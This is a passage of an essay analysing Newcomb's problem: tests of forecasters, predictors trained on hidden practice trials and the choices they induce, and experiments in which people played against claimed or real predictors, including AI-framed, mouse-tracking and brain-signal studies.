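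Sandroni proved a more general result that does not depend on calibration. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of periods and would pass someone who knew the true probabilities with a probability of, say, 95%, then a forecaster who knows only the test can also pass it with a probability of 95%, on every sequence. This is easiest to see with a single period, because a tester who must not fail someone who knows the true probabilities has almost no grounds for failing anybody after one day's weather. Keeping the test secret does not obviously help, because a forecaster who doesn't know which of several good tests will be used can prepare for a random mixture of them, which is itself a good test.

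These theorems show that an ignorant forecaster could pass, but not that it could do so with little computation. Foster and Vohra describe a test, devised by Vohra and Lance Fortnow, that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. They conclude that people should be suspicious when a forecaster passes a simple test but is vastly more complicated than the test. A thirty-line program that counts choices is not manipulating a calibration test. If such a simple predictor succeeds without showing any real knowledge, the likelier reason is a lopsided population.

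### A test that resists manipulation

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, found a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. The forecaster must state in advance a probability for every possible course of events. The test assigns a set of sequences to each prediction, and the prediction passes if the outcome is in its set. The set is certain to contain the outcome if the prediction is true, and has probability zero under nearly all rival predictions. For a prediction of independent choices with a 30% chance of one-boxing, the set could contain the sequences in which the share of one-boxing settles at 30%. Whatever randomised strategy an ignorant forecaster uses, there are infinitely many sequences on which it is certain to fail.

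Dekel and Feinberg's test can never pass a forecaster in finite time, though it can reject a false prediction after finitely many periods if the tester accepts a small risk of rejecting a true one. Their proof also uses the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that mathematicians can neither prove nor refute from the usual axioms. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later found a proof that doesn't need it. The test requires a complete prediction, so it can't be used on a forecaster with good instincts but no theory, who, as Dekel and Feinberg put it, feels tomorrow's weather in their bones. It could be used on a program that turned every history into a probability, because the code would amount to a complete prediction. After 25 games, however, a tester could have rejected the program but not passed it.

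Dekel and Feinberg's test lets the tester see the prediction beforehand, but it works without the prediction changing the probabilities of the outcome. Its strength comes from what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. Foster and Vohra report that when Olszewski and Sandroni limited testers to the forecasts made along the actual sequence of events, ignorant forecasters could pass again.

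Even this test does not measure whether a prediction is useful. Dekel and Feinberg note that a prediction of independent 50% chances will still pass if the sequence alternates. They also point out that testing becomes far easier if the tester can rule out most processes from the start. If every choice is independent and has the same unknown probability of one-boxing, the long-run share of one-boxing is enough to separate true predictions from false ones. The sample sizes of 29, 59 and 299 also assume independent trials, which is why they seem so manageable compared with the theorems.

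Testers can also compare forecasters. Foster and Vohra describe tests that identify an informed forecaster in a group without prior knowledge of the process, provided that the group contains one. If it doesn't, every forecaster may still pass. Scoring rules such as the Brier score work well for these comparisons, but they cannot certify a single forecaster in isolation. For a predictor of Newcomb choices, the obvious rival is the rule that gives every player the population's average chance of one-boxing. Beating this rule by a clear margin, on players chosen beforehand and including a fair number of two-boxers, would be better evidence of skill than any percentage of correct predictions.

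## What should a player choose when any game might be a trial?

A predictor may face a lopsided population because most people happen to one-box, but its use of hidden trials can also lead players to one-box. A player who knows that any game might be a trial has a reason to take one box that is absent from the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and a causal reasoner can accept it. Rachel, the two-boxer in Joyce's example, would take both boxes from Omega but should take only one from a well-designed hidden-trial program.

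A player's choice in the real game cannot change what is in the opaque box. But she doesn't know whether she is in the real game, and if she is in a trial, her choice helps determine the later prediction. How much this should influence her choice depends on how the program turns trials into a prediction and how it decides when to stop running them.

### Copying the latest trial

Under the simplest rule, the program predicts that the player will repeat their choice from the game before. Suppose that the first game is always a trial, and that each later game the player reaches is the real one with chance h. Rachel knows the rule and the value of h, and the visible box holds the usual $1,000. If she takes both boxes in the present game instead of one, there are three possibilities:

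| Present game | Chance | Chance if h = 0.1 | Effect of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real game | h | 10% | Gains $1,000 |
| A trial, with the real game next | h(1 − h) | 9% | Loses $1,000,000 |
| A trial, with another trial next | (1 − h)² | 81% | None, because the next choice replaces this one |

Taking both boxes once therefore gains $1,000h and loses $1,000,000h(1 − h) in expectation. At h = 0.1, Rachel gains $100 and loses $90,000. One-boxing is better when h is below 99.9%.

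This holds whatever Rachel did earlier and whatever she plans to do later. If the present game is real, her previous choice has already determined what is in the opaque box, and taking the visible box too adds $1,000 either way. If the next game is real, her present choice determines whether the opaque box will contain the million, however many boxes she takes then. A causal reasoner should therefore one-box in every game, and will leave with $1,000,000.

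Evidential reasoning leads to the same choice. Rachel remembers her last choice, so if this game is real, she already knows what the opaque box holds, and her choice now gives her no further evidence about it. But her choice still matters for the next game, because if she one-boxes now, the opaque box will be full then.

Choosing at random doesn't help her. If she one-boxes with probability p in each game, independently, her expected winnings are

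1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

The computer scientist Aaronson gives this formula in his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, for a predictor that knows p and fills the box with probability p. The formula also fits a program that copies the latest trial, because the player one-boxed in that trial with probability p. Every percentage point of one-boxing that Rachel gives up costs her $9,990.

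### Why the prediction comes true

The program's prediction that Rachel will one-box is correct because the trials gave her a reason to do so. The prediction does not show what she would do in Newcomb's problem, where she would take both boxes.

Suppose 100 people play, and 40 of them would take one box from Omega while 60 would take both. If they all follow the argument above, they all one-box, and the program has a perfect record. That record can't be used to tell the 40 apart from the 60, and because it includes no two-boxers, it isn't evidence of a gap either.

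The commenter who proposed the program partly recognised this, writing that it could be seen as coercing players into being one-boxers or two-boxers if they want to play at all. In economic models of deliberate concealment, people also act against type because someone is watching, though here the 60 lose nothing by doing so. The prediction is still useful for knowing what players will do under this program, but it is a poor guide to what they would do without the trials.

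The incentive to one-box doesn't require an accurate predictor. If a player one-boxes at random nine times in ten, a program that copies the latest trial will predict their choice correctly only 82% of the time. The box will contain the million 90% of the time whether the player takes one box or two in the real game, so the choice is no evidence of what's inside. But at h = 0.1, one-boxing in any game after the first is worth $89,900 more in expectation than two-boxing, because the game might be a trial.

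### When a deviation costs nothing

The commenter's program predicts the player's more common choice, which gives a much weaker incentive to one-box. Once one-boxing is at least two games ahead, Rachel can take both boxes and one-boxing will still be ahead. If the game was real, she gains $1,000. If it was a trial, she loses nothing, provided she goes back to one-boxing before the lead disappears.

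A stricter rule appears in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), which studies games whose players forget what they have done. In one family of these games, a simulator tests an agent, possibly several times, and deploys it only if it behaved as intended every time. The equivalent for Newcomb's problem is to fill the opaque box only if the player has one-boxed in every trial. The three rules compare as follows for a player who has one-boxed so far and would otherwise continue, with h = 0.1:

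| The program predicts one-boxing if | Expected gain from one two-boxing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The latest trial was a one-boxing | $100 | $90,000 |
| Most trials were one-boxings, with a lead of at least two | $100 | $0 |
| Every trial was a one-boxing | $100 | $900,000 |

The strict rule gives the strongest incentive to one-box, but after a single mistake, the player knows that the opaque box will be empty and has no reason to one-box again.

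Under majority vote, Rachel can exploit her lead repeatedly. She one-boxes in games 1 and 2, then alternates between taking both boxes and taking one. After the first game, one-boxing is always ahead by one or two, so the program predicts one-boxing every time. In a long session, she takes both boxes in just under half of the games. At h = 0.1, she takes both in the real game about 47% of the time and wins $1,000,474 on average. The program is right whenever she takes one box and wrong whenever she takes both, as it would be if it had filled the box without watching her.

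Announcing a minimum number of trials helps her further. If the program announces at least five, she can one-box in those without losing anything and then take both boxes in the next four games, with one-boxing still ahead by five to four. Both of these plans exploit majority vote itself, so they don't depend on the reversed test in the posted code, as the plan of one-boxing six times and then switching for good does.

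The stopping rule the commenter probably intended would defeat the alternating plan by keeping Rachel in the trials. But it would penalise small deviations by delaying the real game, not by leaving the box empty. A player who took both boxes in every twentieth game would usually face no delay.

Majority vote predicts a player who one-boxes at random nine times in ten with 90% accuracy, compared with 82% for copying the latest trial. More data helps with players who have a habit and don't respond to incentives. With players who do respond, the program predicts better using only the latest choice, so its long calibration phase adds very little to its predictions.

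### Counting the games

A constant h is important because players can count the games they have played. Suppose instead that the program has a maximum number of trials and the player knows it. After that many trials, the player knows the next game is real. If the program predicts that the player will repeat their choice from the latest trial, the player can one-box until then and take both boxes in the real game, for $1,001,000.

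The general condition is simple. Let f(k) be the probability, before play begins, that game k is the real one. Taking both boxes in game k gains $1,000 if game k is real and loses $1,000,000 if game k + 1 is real. The player should therefore one-box as long as

f(k + 1) > f(k) ÷ 1,000.

If the real game is equally likely to be any of twenty games, this holds for every game except the last, because no game can follow it.

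In the posted code, a steady one-boxer plays at least 6 and at most 25 trials, so the real game is one of games 7 to 26. When the player reaches game 7, the chance that it is real is 1 in 20. The chance rises to 1 in 10 at game 17 and 1 in 2 at game 25, and game 26 is certain to be real. One session in twenty reaches game 26, where a player who has kept count can safely take both boxes.

Knowing which game is last doesn't remove the reason to take one box in earlier games, because the program follows a fixed rule and does not reason about the player. Under the copying rule, the choice in game 25 still determines the prediction for game 26, so taking both boxes in game 25 gains $500 and loses $500,000 in expectation. In many other repeated games, a known last round does remove the reason to cooperate earlier. If both players expect to stop cooperating at the end, neither can gain by cooperating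 in the round before, and the same argument applies to each earlier round.

A more sophisticated predictor could do worse. If it inferred that the player would take both boxes in game 26, it would leave the opaque box in that game empty whatever happened in game 25. The player would then have no reason to one-box in game 25, the predictor could infer that too, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier game, back to the first.

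When the chance of ending is a constant h, another game is always possible. The probability that game k + 1 is the real one is always 1 − h times the probability for game k. At h = 0.1 that ratio is 0.9, far above the one-thousandth required. A player is therefore in the same position after sixty games as after six.

The disadvantage is that the program has no guaranteed finishing time. At h = 0.1, a session has ten trials on average, but about 7% of sessions have more than 25. The programmer could set a maximum of 200 trials, which fewer than one session in a billion would reach.

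### The chooser as a simulation

Aaronson uses the same kind of uncertainty to defend one-boxing in the ordinary problem, without any trials. He points out that a chooser can base the decision on anything, such as whether a few remembered words contain an odd number of letters. A reliable predictor must therefore be able to follow the chooser's whole train of thought, and Aaronson counts anything that can do this as a copy of the chooser. A person looking at the boxes cannot tell whether they are the original or the copy inside the predictor. If they are the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the original's box.

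Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that a causal reasoner who gives each possibility an even chance expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, by one-boxing rather than two-boxing. They point out that the chooser influences either the prediction or the physical choice, never both. Likewise, in a hidden trial, a choice can affect a later prediction or the present payout, but not both.

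Hidden trials require fewer assumptions than simulations do. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) makes a similar calculation for a predictor that simulates the player's thoughts. He assumes that the simulation is conscious and that it cares how much the original will receive, even though the predictor will presumably switch it off. He thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care. But if it didn't, it should choose as if it were the original, and causal reasoning would again recommend both boxes. In a hidden trial, the person choosing is the person who will collect the money later, so ordinary self-interest is enough. The program can also be honest, because it tells everyone at the start to expect trials, whereas a simulated player has to believe that the boxes are ready when they aren't.

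One of Aaronson's readers objected that a predictor only has to predict how many boxes a person will take, which may require modelling only a small part of the brain. The reader also suggested that if Aaronson's argument became famous, a predictor could check whether each person knew and accepted it. It would then predict that nearly everybody would one-box, so players could safely take both boxes. Hidden trials are less exposed to this problem because the program records what players do, regardless of which arguments they accept. Under the copying rule, a player who accepts the argument but takes both boxes in the last trial will find the opaque box empty.

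### What a player remembers

The comparison with simulation fails when it comes to memory. A simulated copy starts with the same memories as the original, so it cannot count how many times the predictor has run it, which game theorists call imperfect recall. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), which models tests of AI systems as games, treats an AI that cannot tell testing from deployment as equivalent to one that cannot recall having completed the test. This equivalence works for two copies of one system, but a human player who cannot tell a trial from the real game may still remember every game so far.

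Cooper and colleagues build this kind of forgetting into their definition of a decision problem. Their agent chooses a single policy, possibly a random one, that cannot depend on which stage the agent has reached. But a human player can follow a policy such as "one box until game 25, then both" or "both boxes whenever one-boxing is two ahead".

Neal calculates what this is worth against a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If the original and the simulations all randomise independently, the best policy is to one-box with a probability of about 99.983%, which gains an expected eight cents over always one-boxing. The copies would do better if they could take turns taking both boxes, but none of them knows what the others have done. Rachel can coordinate her own choices across games, and her alternating plan gains an average of $474.

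A forgetful player can also profit if the predictor uses more trials. If it based its prediction on the majority of 25 independent choices, the best random policy would be to one-box about 85% of the time, with an expected gain of about $133. Memory makes a majority vote much easier to exploit.

Memory removes one difficulty in working out the chance that a game is real. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin, simulating the player after tails and filling the box at random after heads, so it is right 75% of the time. A player facing the boxes then has to estimate the chance of being the simulation. On one view it is 1 in 4, and on another it is 1 in 3, because tails produces two choosers and heads only one. One-boxing is better on both views, by about $249,000 and $333,000 respectively. In hidden trials, a player who remembers having played six games knows that this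 is the seventh, and the chance that it is real is h.

### Before and after the last piece of data

The philosopher Simon Burgess divides Newcomb's problem into two stages. The first ends when the predictor obtains the last information it will use. The player can influence the prediction only during this stage, and should commit to one-boxing then. Burgess argues that in the second stage the evidence supports taking both boxes.

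Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares this with the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers you a fortune if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You receive the money for the intention alone, so by tomorrow you will have no reason to drink. Burgess concludes that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

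If the program announced its trials, a player could follow Burgess's advice exactly by one-boxing in every trial and taking both boxes in the real game. With hidden trials, the second stage still begins after the last trial, but the player cannot tell that it has begun. The player therefore keeps one-boxing in the second stage for the same reason as in the first, even though that reason no longer applies.

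Another of Aaronson's readers made much the same distinction as Burgess. Aaronson replied that the problem is strange because it treats the two moments as identical. In hidden trials the moments are separate, but the player cannot tell them apart.

The program also has no access to intentions, so it counts only what players do in hidden trials. If a player intends to one-box but takes both boxes in a trial, the program counts that as two-boxing. The player therefore has a reason to take one box in a trial, not merely to intend to.

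### Is this still Newcomb's problem?

The commenter called this an unmodified Newcomb's problem because the trials only supply the accurate predictor that the problem requires. Someone who watched only the final game would see a predictor fill the boxes, hide its forecast and then let the player choose.

But the player doesn't know it is the final game. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega sets down the boxes and flies away, so the player knows nothing they do can affect the contents, and the two-boxer argues from that knowledge. In hidden trials, the player always has to consider that the present choice might influence a later prediction. The commenter replies that this is not a repeated Newcomb game, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a single payout is enough to make influencing the prediction worthwhile.

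Neal lists the conditions that a situation must meet to count as a Newcomb problem. Three of them are particularly relevant:

| Neal's condition | The real game after hidden trials |
|---|---|
| The predictor fills the boxes before the player deliberates | Met, but the player doesn't know it |
| The player has no motive to influence a later prediction | Not met, because the game might be a trial |
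| Given the choice, nothing the player knows changes the chance that the prediction is right | Not met if the player knows the rule and remembers the trials |

Neal thinks the second condition probably means nobody can play more than once. The commenter could reply that unpaid trials don't count as playing, but those trials still give the player the motive that the condition excludes.

The first two failures may not be decisive. Neal acknowledges that a player who might be a simulation could also fall outside the standard problem, but he still considers what that player should do if the case is allowed. Anyone who accepts the simulation version as a Newcomb problem can hardly reject hidden trials merely because the player doesn't know whether the choice comes before or after the prediction.

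The third failure is harder to excuse. If the program copies the latest trial, Rachel one-boxed in that trial, and the present game is real, then the program has predicted one-boxing. It is certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. Neal finds the same fault in a published story about an oracle, Cassandra, who asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so she has no dilemma.

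Rachel has no dilemma either. While the real game remains hidden, causal and evidential reasoning both favor taking one box. If the program announced the real game, she would know the million was there, and both would favor taking two. Neal considers a conflict between the two kinds of reasoning essential to Newcomb's problem, but a player who understands the copying rule faces no such conflict in either version. Neal also argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the player's thoughts. Hidden trials can achieve such accuracy without a simulation, but they do it by giving players a reason to be predictable, so they are not a counterexample to his claim about Newcomb's problem.

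The player could still face a genuine dilemma if they knew only that some predictor had learned from the practice games, and the program then announced the real one. The player could not affect the opaque box or work out what is in it, and might reasonably treat their choice as evidence about the prediction. But the commenter hid the real game because players who hear such an announcement may abandon the habit that the predictor has learned.

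## What happened when real people played against a predictor?

Experimenters have offered people Newcomb's boxes since the 1970s, but usually without a working predictor. They told the players there was a predictor and decided for themselves what went into the opaque box. Such experiments can show how the idea of being predicted changes people's choices, but not whether anyone can predict those choices. The evidence on that comes from a few studies of mouse movements and brain signals.

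### An AI that predicted nothing

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. In the basic game, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Players in the AI groups read that an AI system had already predicted their choice, that Box B held $3 only if the system had predicted one-boxing, and that nothing they did could now change the contents. They were not told how accurate the system was. Players in the comparison groups read that a random device had determined the contents.

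None of the four studies used an algorithm to predict people's choices. In the first, the program gave one-boxing as its prediction for everyone in the AI group, so one-boxers got $3 and two-boxers got $4.

In the first study, the AI was a picture of a robot whose eyes followed the player's cursor. In the second, some players saw only the words "AI system", while others exchanged eight messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot was instructed to make players feel understood and predicted, and to end by saying that it knew what they would do next. In the third, players responded to imagined situations for a fixed fee.

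| Study | Comparison | One-boxed with AI | One-boxed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | Robot picture or picker wheel | 41% | 26% |
| 2 (601 people) | "AI system" or random generator, by name only | 45.0% | 15.3% |
| 2 | Chat with the AI or ten practice draws | 42.0% | 15.3% |
| 3 (303 people) | Imagined AI prediction or no prediction | 26.7% | 10.6% |

Across the first two studies combined, the AI framing multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Adding the chat did not increase the effect of the label alone. In the comparison groups, where the "predictor" was a wheel or a random generator, between 15% and 26% of players still gave up a dollar. The same causes presumably operated in the AI groups, so the framing explains only the difference between the groups.

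Naito and Shirado also report that the shift towards one-boxing cut players' earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. This range comes from the share of players who one-boxed, which was 42.9% in the AI groups of the first two studies. If Box B is always full, each one-boxer gives up $1 out of a possible $4, and if it is always empty, each gives up the only dollar available. Both ends of the range assume that the contents of Box B don't depend on what the player chooses. If the predictor were right 80% of the time about both kinds of player, one-boxers would average $2.40 and two-boxers $1.60.

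The third study used imagined situations closer to ordinary life. In one, a company that has interviewed a job-seeker makes an offer only if it predicts that the person will not interview elsewhere. The company has already made its final decision when another company offers the person an interview. Declining that interview corresponds to one-boxing. Participants one-boxed more often when the predictor was a human expert (36.6%) than when it was an AI (26.7%), so the effect does not depend on the predictor being an AI.

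One of these situations may not be a Newcomb problem. A phone company gives a discount to customers it predicts will use little data, and each customer then decides whether to claim a free data coupon. The company has predicted the type of customer, not the decision about the coupon. That makes it more like Yudkowsky's being that rewards a gene than like Omega, and a customer who declines the coupon may be giving up free data for very weak evidence of a discount.

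### Did the one-boxers reason from the evidence?

Naito and Shirado think the AI framing moved people from causal towards evidential reasoning. This can be checked using their payoffs. If the predictor's accuracy is a for one-boxers and b for two-boxers, one-boxing is worth $3 × a and two-boxing is worth $1 + $3 × (1 − b), so an evidential reasoner should one-box only if a + b exceeds 4/3. If the predictor is equally accurate with both kinds of player, its accuracy has to exceed two thirds, compared with 50.05% at the usual stakes.

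In the second study, players estimated the AI's accuracy after choosing but before seeing the result. They imagined playing 100 times and said how often the AI would predict the choice they had just made. The average estimate was 62.1% in the group that saw only the label, 62.9% in the group that chatted, and about 50% for the random generator. At 62% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so an evidential reasoner with the average belief would take both boxes.

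An average can hide large differences between players. Someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time has a good evidential case for one-boxing, even if many others say 50%. But if such beliefs determined players' choices, one-boxers should have given higher estimates than two-boxers, and Naito and Shirado found no significant difference in either AI group (p = 0.080 and p = 0.634). The estimates are also an incomplete measure of the relevant belief, because players were asked only about the choice they made, so a one-boxer's answer gives a but not b.

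Naito and Shirado respond by adding a second factor, which they call internal coherence: the degree to which people expect to do what they anticipate doing. Because of this factor, two players can agree about the AI's accuracy and still choose differently. Someone with high coherence treats the final choice as a sign of what the AI foresaw. Someone with low coherence thinks that the AI may have foreseen the plan but that the final choice can still depart from it, and so takes the extra dollar.

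Naito and Shirado fitted a statistical model in which players mix the two kinds of reasoning, and higher coherence means more evidential reasoning. Estimated coherence was 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random generator. But there was only an 82.6% probability that coherence was higher with the AI, which they acknowledge is not decisive.

The mixed model also fits less well than its first place suggests. On one of the paper's measures of error, where lower is better, it scores 713, compared with 716 for purely evidential reasoning, 729 for purely causal reasoning and 830 for coin-tossing. A model with no psychology, just one fixed rate of one-boxing for the AI players and another for everyone else, would score about 673. The mixed model therefore misses most of the difference between the groups, which it was meant to explain.

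Some players explained their choices. One one-boxer used evidential reasoning, writing that they would normally take the safe option but, assuming the AI was highly accurate, saw that committing to Box B gave the best return. However, three of the six one-boxers whom Naito and Shirado quote as representative said they expected the AI to predict the cautious choice, so they did the opposite.

This makes no sense under the rules of the game. If the AI has predicted two-boxing, Box B is empty, and a player who takes only Box B gets nothing. These players seem to have thought the goal was to outwit the AI, although everyone had passed a comprehension check. Six quotations are too few to show how common the mistake was, but they do show that a player in this experiment may one-box without treating the choice as evidence.

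Other one-boxers may have been gambling on the larger sum. People who were more willing to take risks one-boxed more often, as did people who knew more about AI. Beliefs about free will and determinism made no difference.

### Five rounds with a fixed prediction

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each. The AI always predicted one-boxing for 100 of them and two-boxing for the other 101, but the players weren't told this. They were paid their average winnings over the five rounds.

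| | Player takes one box | Player takes both |
|---|---|---|
| AI always predicts one-boxing | $3, prediction right | $4, prediction wrong |
| AI always predicts two-boxing | $0, prediction wrong | $1, prediction right |

About half of the players one-boxed in the first round. That share stayed level in the group with the full box but fell to 30.6% by the fifth round in the group with the empty box. This raised the AI's overall accuracy from 50.7% to 59.2%, or 17 more correct predictions among 201 players, even though its predictions had not changed.

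Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an arbitrary prediction causes the predicted behaviour. A simpler explanation is that players who kept finding Box B empty learned to take the dollar.

The simpler explanation accounts for both groups. One-boxers with the full box received $3 every round, so they had little reason to change. Those with the empty box received nothing and could see from the results that they would have received $1 by taking both. One-boxing didn't become more common in the group where the AI predicted it, as it should have if people had been deferring to the AI's authority.

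The prediction helped make itself true in a looser sense, because it left the box empty and finding it empty changed people's behaviour. But people would presumably have changed their behaviour in the same way if the box had been empty without any prediction. Testing this requires a group that finds Box B empty five times and never hears of a predictor. Naito and Shirado left out a random-generator group because they thought a random device could not convey a lasting expectation about the player without deception. But one random draw, made beforehand and applied to all five rounds, would have produced the same run of full or empty boxes without deceiving anyone.

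Players also responded more to the results than the averages suggest. Naito and Shirado report that average belief in the AI's accuracy stayed steady at about 57.6%. In their regression, however, belief rose by about one point a round in the group with the empty box and fell by slightly more than one point a round in the other group.

They also say that the effect of the AI persisted after repeated failures, because 30.6% still one-boxed in the fifth and last round, against 15.3% in the second study's random groups. This claim is too strong. Only players who had one-boxed in all four earlier rounds had seen the AI fail four times, while those who took both boxes had seen it succeed. The comparison groups had also played only once, and one-boxing in the group with the empty box might well have kept falling in a sixth or seventh round.

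The rise in accuracy means very little for someone building a real predictor, because a program that makes the same forecast for everybody still has a gap of zero. Players could not learn this way from the hidden-trial program anyway, since it shows no winnings until the end.

### A fictitious program with a database

An older experiment, Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), told its players more specifically that the prediction came from a computer program. Shafir and Tversky wanted to avoid a problem with MacCrimmon and Larson's controlled study from 1979, in which 17 of 19 participants one-boxed. Some of those participants may have thought their choice could change a prediction that had already been made.

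*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that Shafir and Tversky described a program that predicted choices from an existing database. The program was fictitious, so nobody used data to predict the choices. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) took one box and 14 took both.

The phrase "previously established database" could refer to the players' own earlier answers or to other people's, and it matters which the players thought it meant. If they thought the database held their own answers, they were in much the same position as a player who learns that some practice games have already taken place. If they thought it held other people's answers, the story gave them only the second of Nozick's two kinds of evidence, a record of how similar people behave.

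Shafir and Tversky held that if backward causation is ruled out, there are no grounds for one-boxing. They concluded that the 65% showed quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence something already settled, even though they don't believe it can. They also treated Newcomb's problem as a case of nonconsequential reasoning, in which people don't work through what they would want in each possible state of the world.

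This diagnosis assumes that causal reasoning is correct. An evidential reasoner who believes the program is accurate will one-box without magical thinking, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The sample is also small. If people in general were evenly split, a group of 40 would divide at least this unevenly about 8% of the time.

Later results suggest that people's choices depend heavily on how the predictor is described. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new studies, one with a majority of one-boxers and the other with a majority of two-boxers, and attributes the reversal to the second study's better control of beliefs about backward causation. Among *Scientific American* readers who wrote in after a 1974 column on the problem, 483 of 652 (74%) chose one box, though they had volunteered their answers and had just read an argument for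 each side. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 31% favoured one box and 40% favoured two.

Someone who always guessed "one box" would have been right 89% of the time in MacCrimmon and Larson's study and 43% of the time with Naito and Shirado's AI groups.

### Predicting from the mouse

The robot whose eyes followed the cursor was only for show, but Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, did use the cursor to predict decisions. They recorded how people moved the mouse while reading about the task and while deciding, and say that this helped them predict 73% of the decisions before people made them. They also found that the consistency of a person's movements before and during the decision was related to how long the person took, which they interpret as a sign of indecision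 between the two options.

The idea is reasonable because a person leaning towards one option may drift towards it, hesitate over it or reread its description, and a mouse records all this without special equipment. In principle this gives a predictor information about the present decision, whereas the hidden-trial program has only past choices.

The 73% is hard to interpret, however, because Tabatabaeian and colleagues published the work as a one-page abstract that gives neither the number of participants nor the share who one-boxed. Without that share, we can't tell whether the 73% reflects any skill. The table applies the lower limit from the earlier discussion of lopsided populations, (A − q) ÷ (1 − q), to an accuracy of 73%.

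| Share making the commoner choice | Score from always guessing it | Smallest gap consistent with 73% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 57%, as in Naito and Shirado's AI groups | 57% | 0.37 |
| 65%, as in Shafir and Tversky's experiment | 65% | 0.23 |
| 74%, as among the magazine's readers | 74% | 0 |

If the participants were like the magazine's readers, someone who ignored the mouse altogether would have done slightly better than the mouse-tracking method.

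The abstract also mentions no test on new players. This is a serious omission because mouse recordings contain many measurements, such as speeds, pauses and changes of direction, and some will match people's choices by luck. Suppose an experimenter has 40 players and 100 yes-or-no measurements that are as random as coin tosses, and picks the one that best separates one-boxers from two-boxers, in whichever direction works. There is about a 48% chance that this measurement will classify at least 29 of the 40 players (72.5%) correctly. On the next 40 players, it would be right about half the time.

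Tabatabaeian and colleagues may have made neither mistake. If their participants were evenly divided and they tested their method on people it had not seen, 73% would be an impressive result. The abstract doesn't say whether those conditions were met, whether the predictions determined what was in the boxes, or whether the participants knew that anyone was analysing their movements. A player who knew could keep the mouse still or move it misleadingly.

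### Predicting from brain signals

Brain signals are harder to control deliberately. In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that a slow electrical signal over the brain's motor areas begins a few hundred milliseconds before people report an urge to move. He could see it only by averaging recordings of at least 40 movements afterward. Later researchers used brain scans to predict individual choices several seconds ahead, but they too did the analysis after the experiment had ended. Haynes (2011), in *Decoding and predicting intentions*, called for experiments that feed predictions back in real time, to test whether people can still reverse a decision after it has been predicted from their brain activity.

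Maoz, Ye and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset*, built a system that predicted choices quickly enough for the predictions to be acted on. They worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Each patient played matching pennies, a two-option version of rock-paper-scissors. After a five-second countdown, the patient and an opponent each raised one hand. The patient won ten cents if the hands were different and lost ten cents if they matched. A patient who finished a game of 50 rounds with more money than the opponent kept the money.

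The patient played against an experimenter who had help from a prediction system. Half a second before the signal to move, the system predicted which hand the patient would raise. It showed the prediction on a screen behind the patient and played a tone in the experimenter's earphone, and the experimenter raised the hand that would beat the predicted choice. The prediction was fixed before the choice and hidden from the patient, and money depended on it.

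The system used recordings from earlier rounds to find electrodes and stretches of time in which the slow signals before left-hand and right-hand movements differed. It trained several simple classifiers on those stretches and predicted each new round by a vote among the best ones. Unlike the hidden-trial program, it had no access to the patient's previous choices.

Maoz and colleagues tested the system live on two patients. It was right 72% of the time with one and 63% with the other. The 63% may be a better guide to how the system would do with new players, because for that patient it used settings that had worked well on average for earlier patients.

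Both figures are easier to interpret than the 73% from the mouse study. A player who favours one hand in matching pennies is easier to beat, so always guessing the more common hand should score not much above 50%. This assumes the patients played sensibly, but in two games, which the researchers discarded, another patient kept raising the right hand whether it won or lost.

When Maoz and colleagues reran the analysis on recordings from seven patients, with enough computing power to use more electrodes, average accuracy rose to 83% for predictions made close to the signal. It rose to 92% when the system could skip the 30% of rounds on which it was least confident, which implies about 62% accuracy on the skipped rounds. Skipping is legitimate because the system decides whether to skip before the player's choice is revealed. But nobody played against this improved version. Maoz and colleagues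 also report choosing the frequency range and some other settings because they gave the best performance, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the method to these patients.

The patients knew that they had electrodes in their heads and that their opponent wanted to match them. Maoz and colleagues do not report what they told the patients about the hidden screen or the earphones. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can predict people who are trying to be unpredictable to an opponent, but not what would happen if they knew that a machine was reading their brain signals.

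*Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* reports another matching-pennies experiment, in which 30 students at the University of Tokyo played inside a brain scanner. One of their opponents was a program that learned to predict and exploit their choices, and here the instructions did tell the players so. Another was a program that followed a fixed random strategy. A cue before each round showed which opponent the student faced. This experiment is closer to hidden trials than the others, because the program learned from the players' choices and the players knew it. But the players had a strong incentive to defeat the program, whereas a player in Newcomb's problem who hopes to win the million wants the predictor to correctly predict one-boxing.

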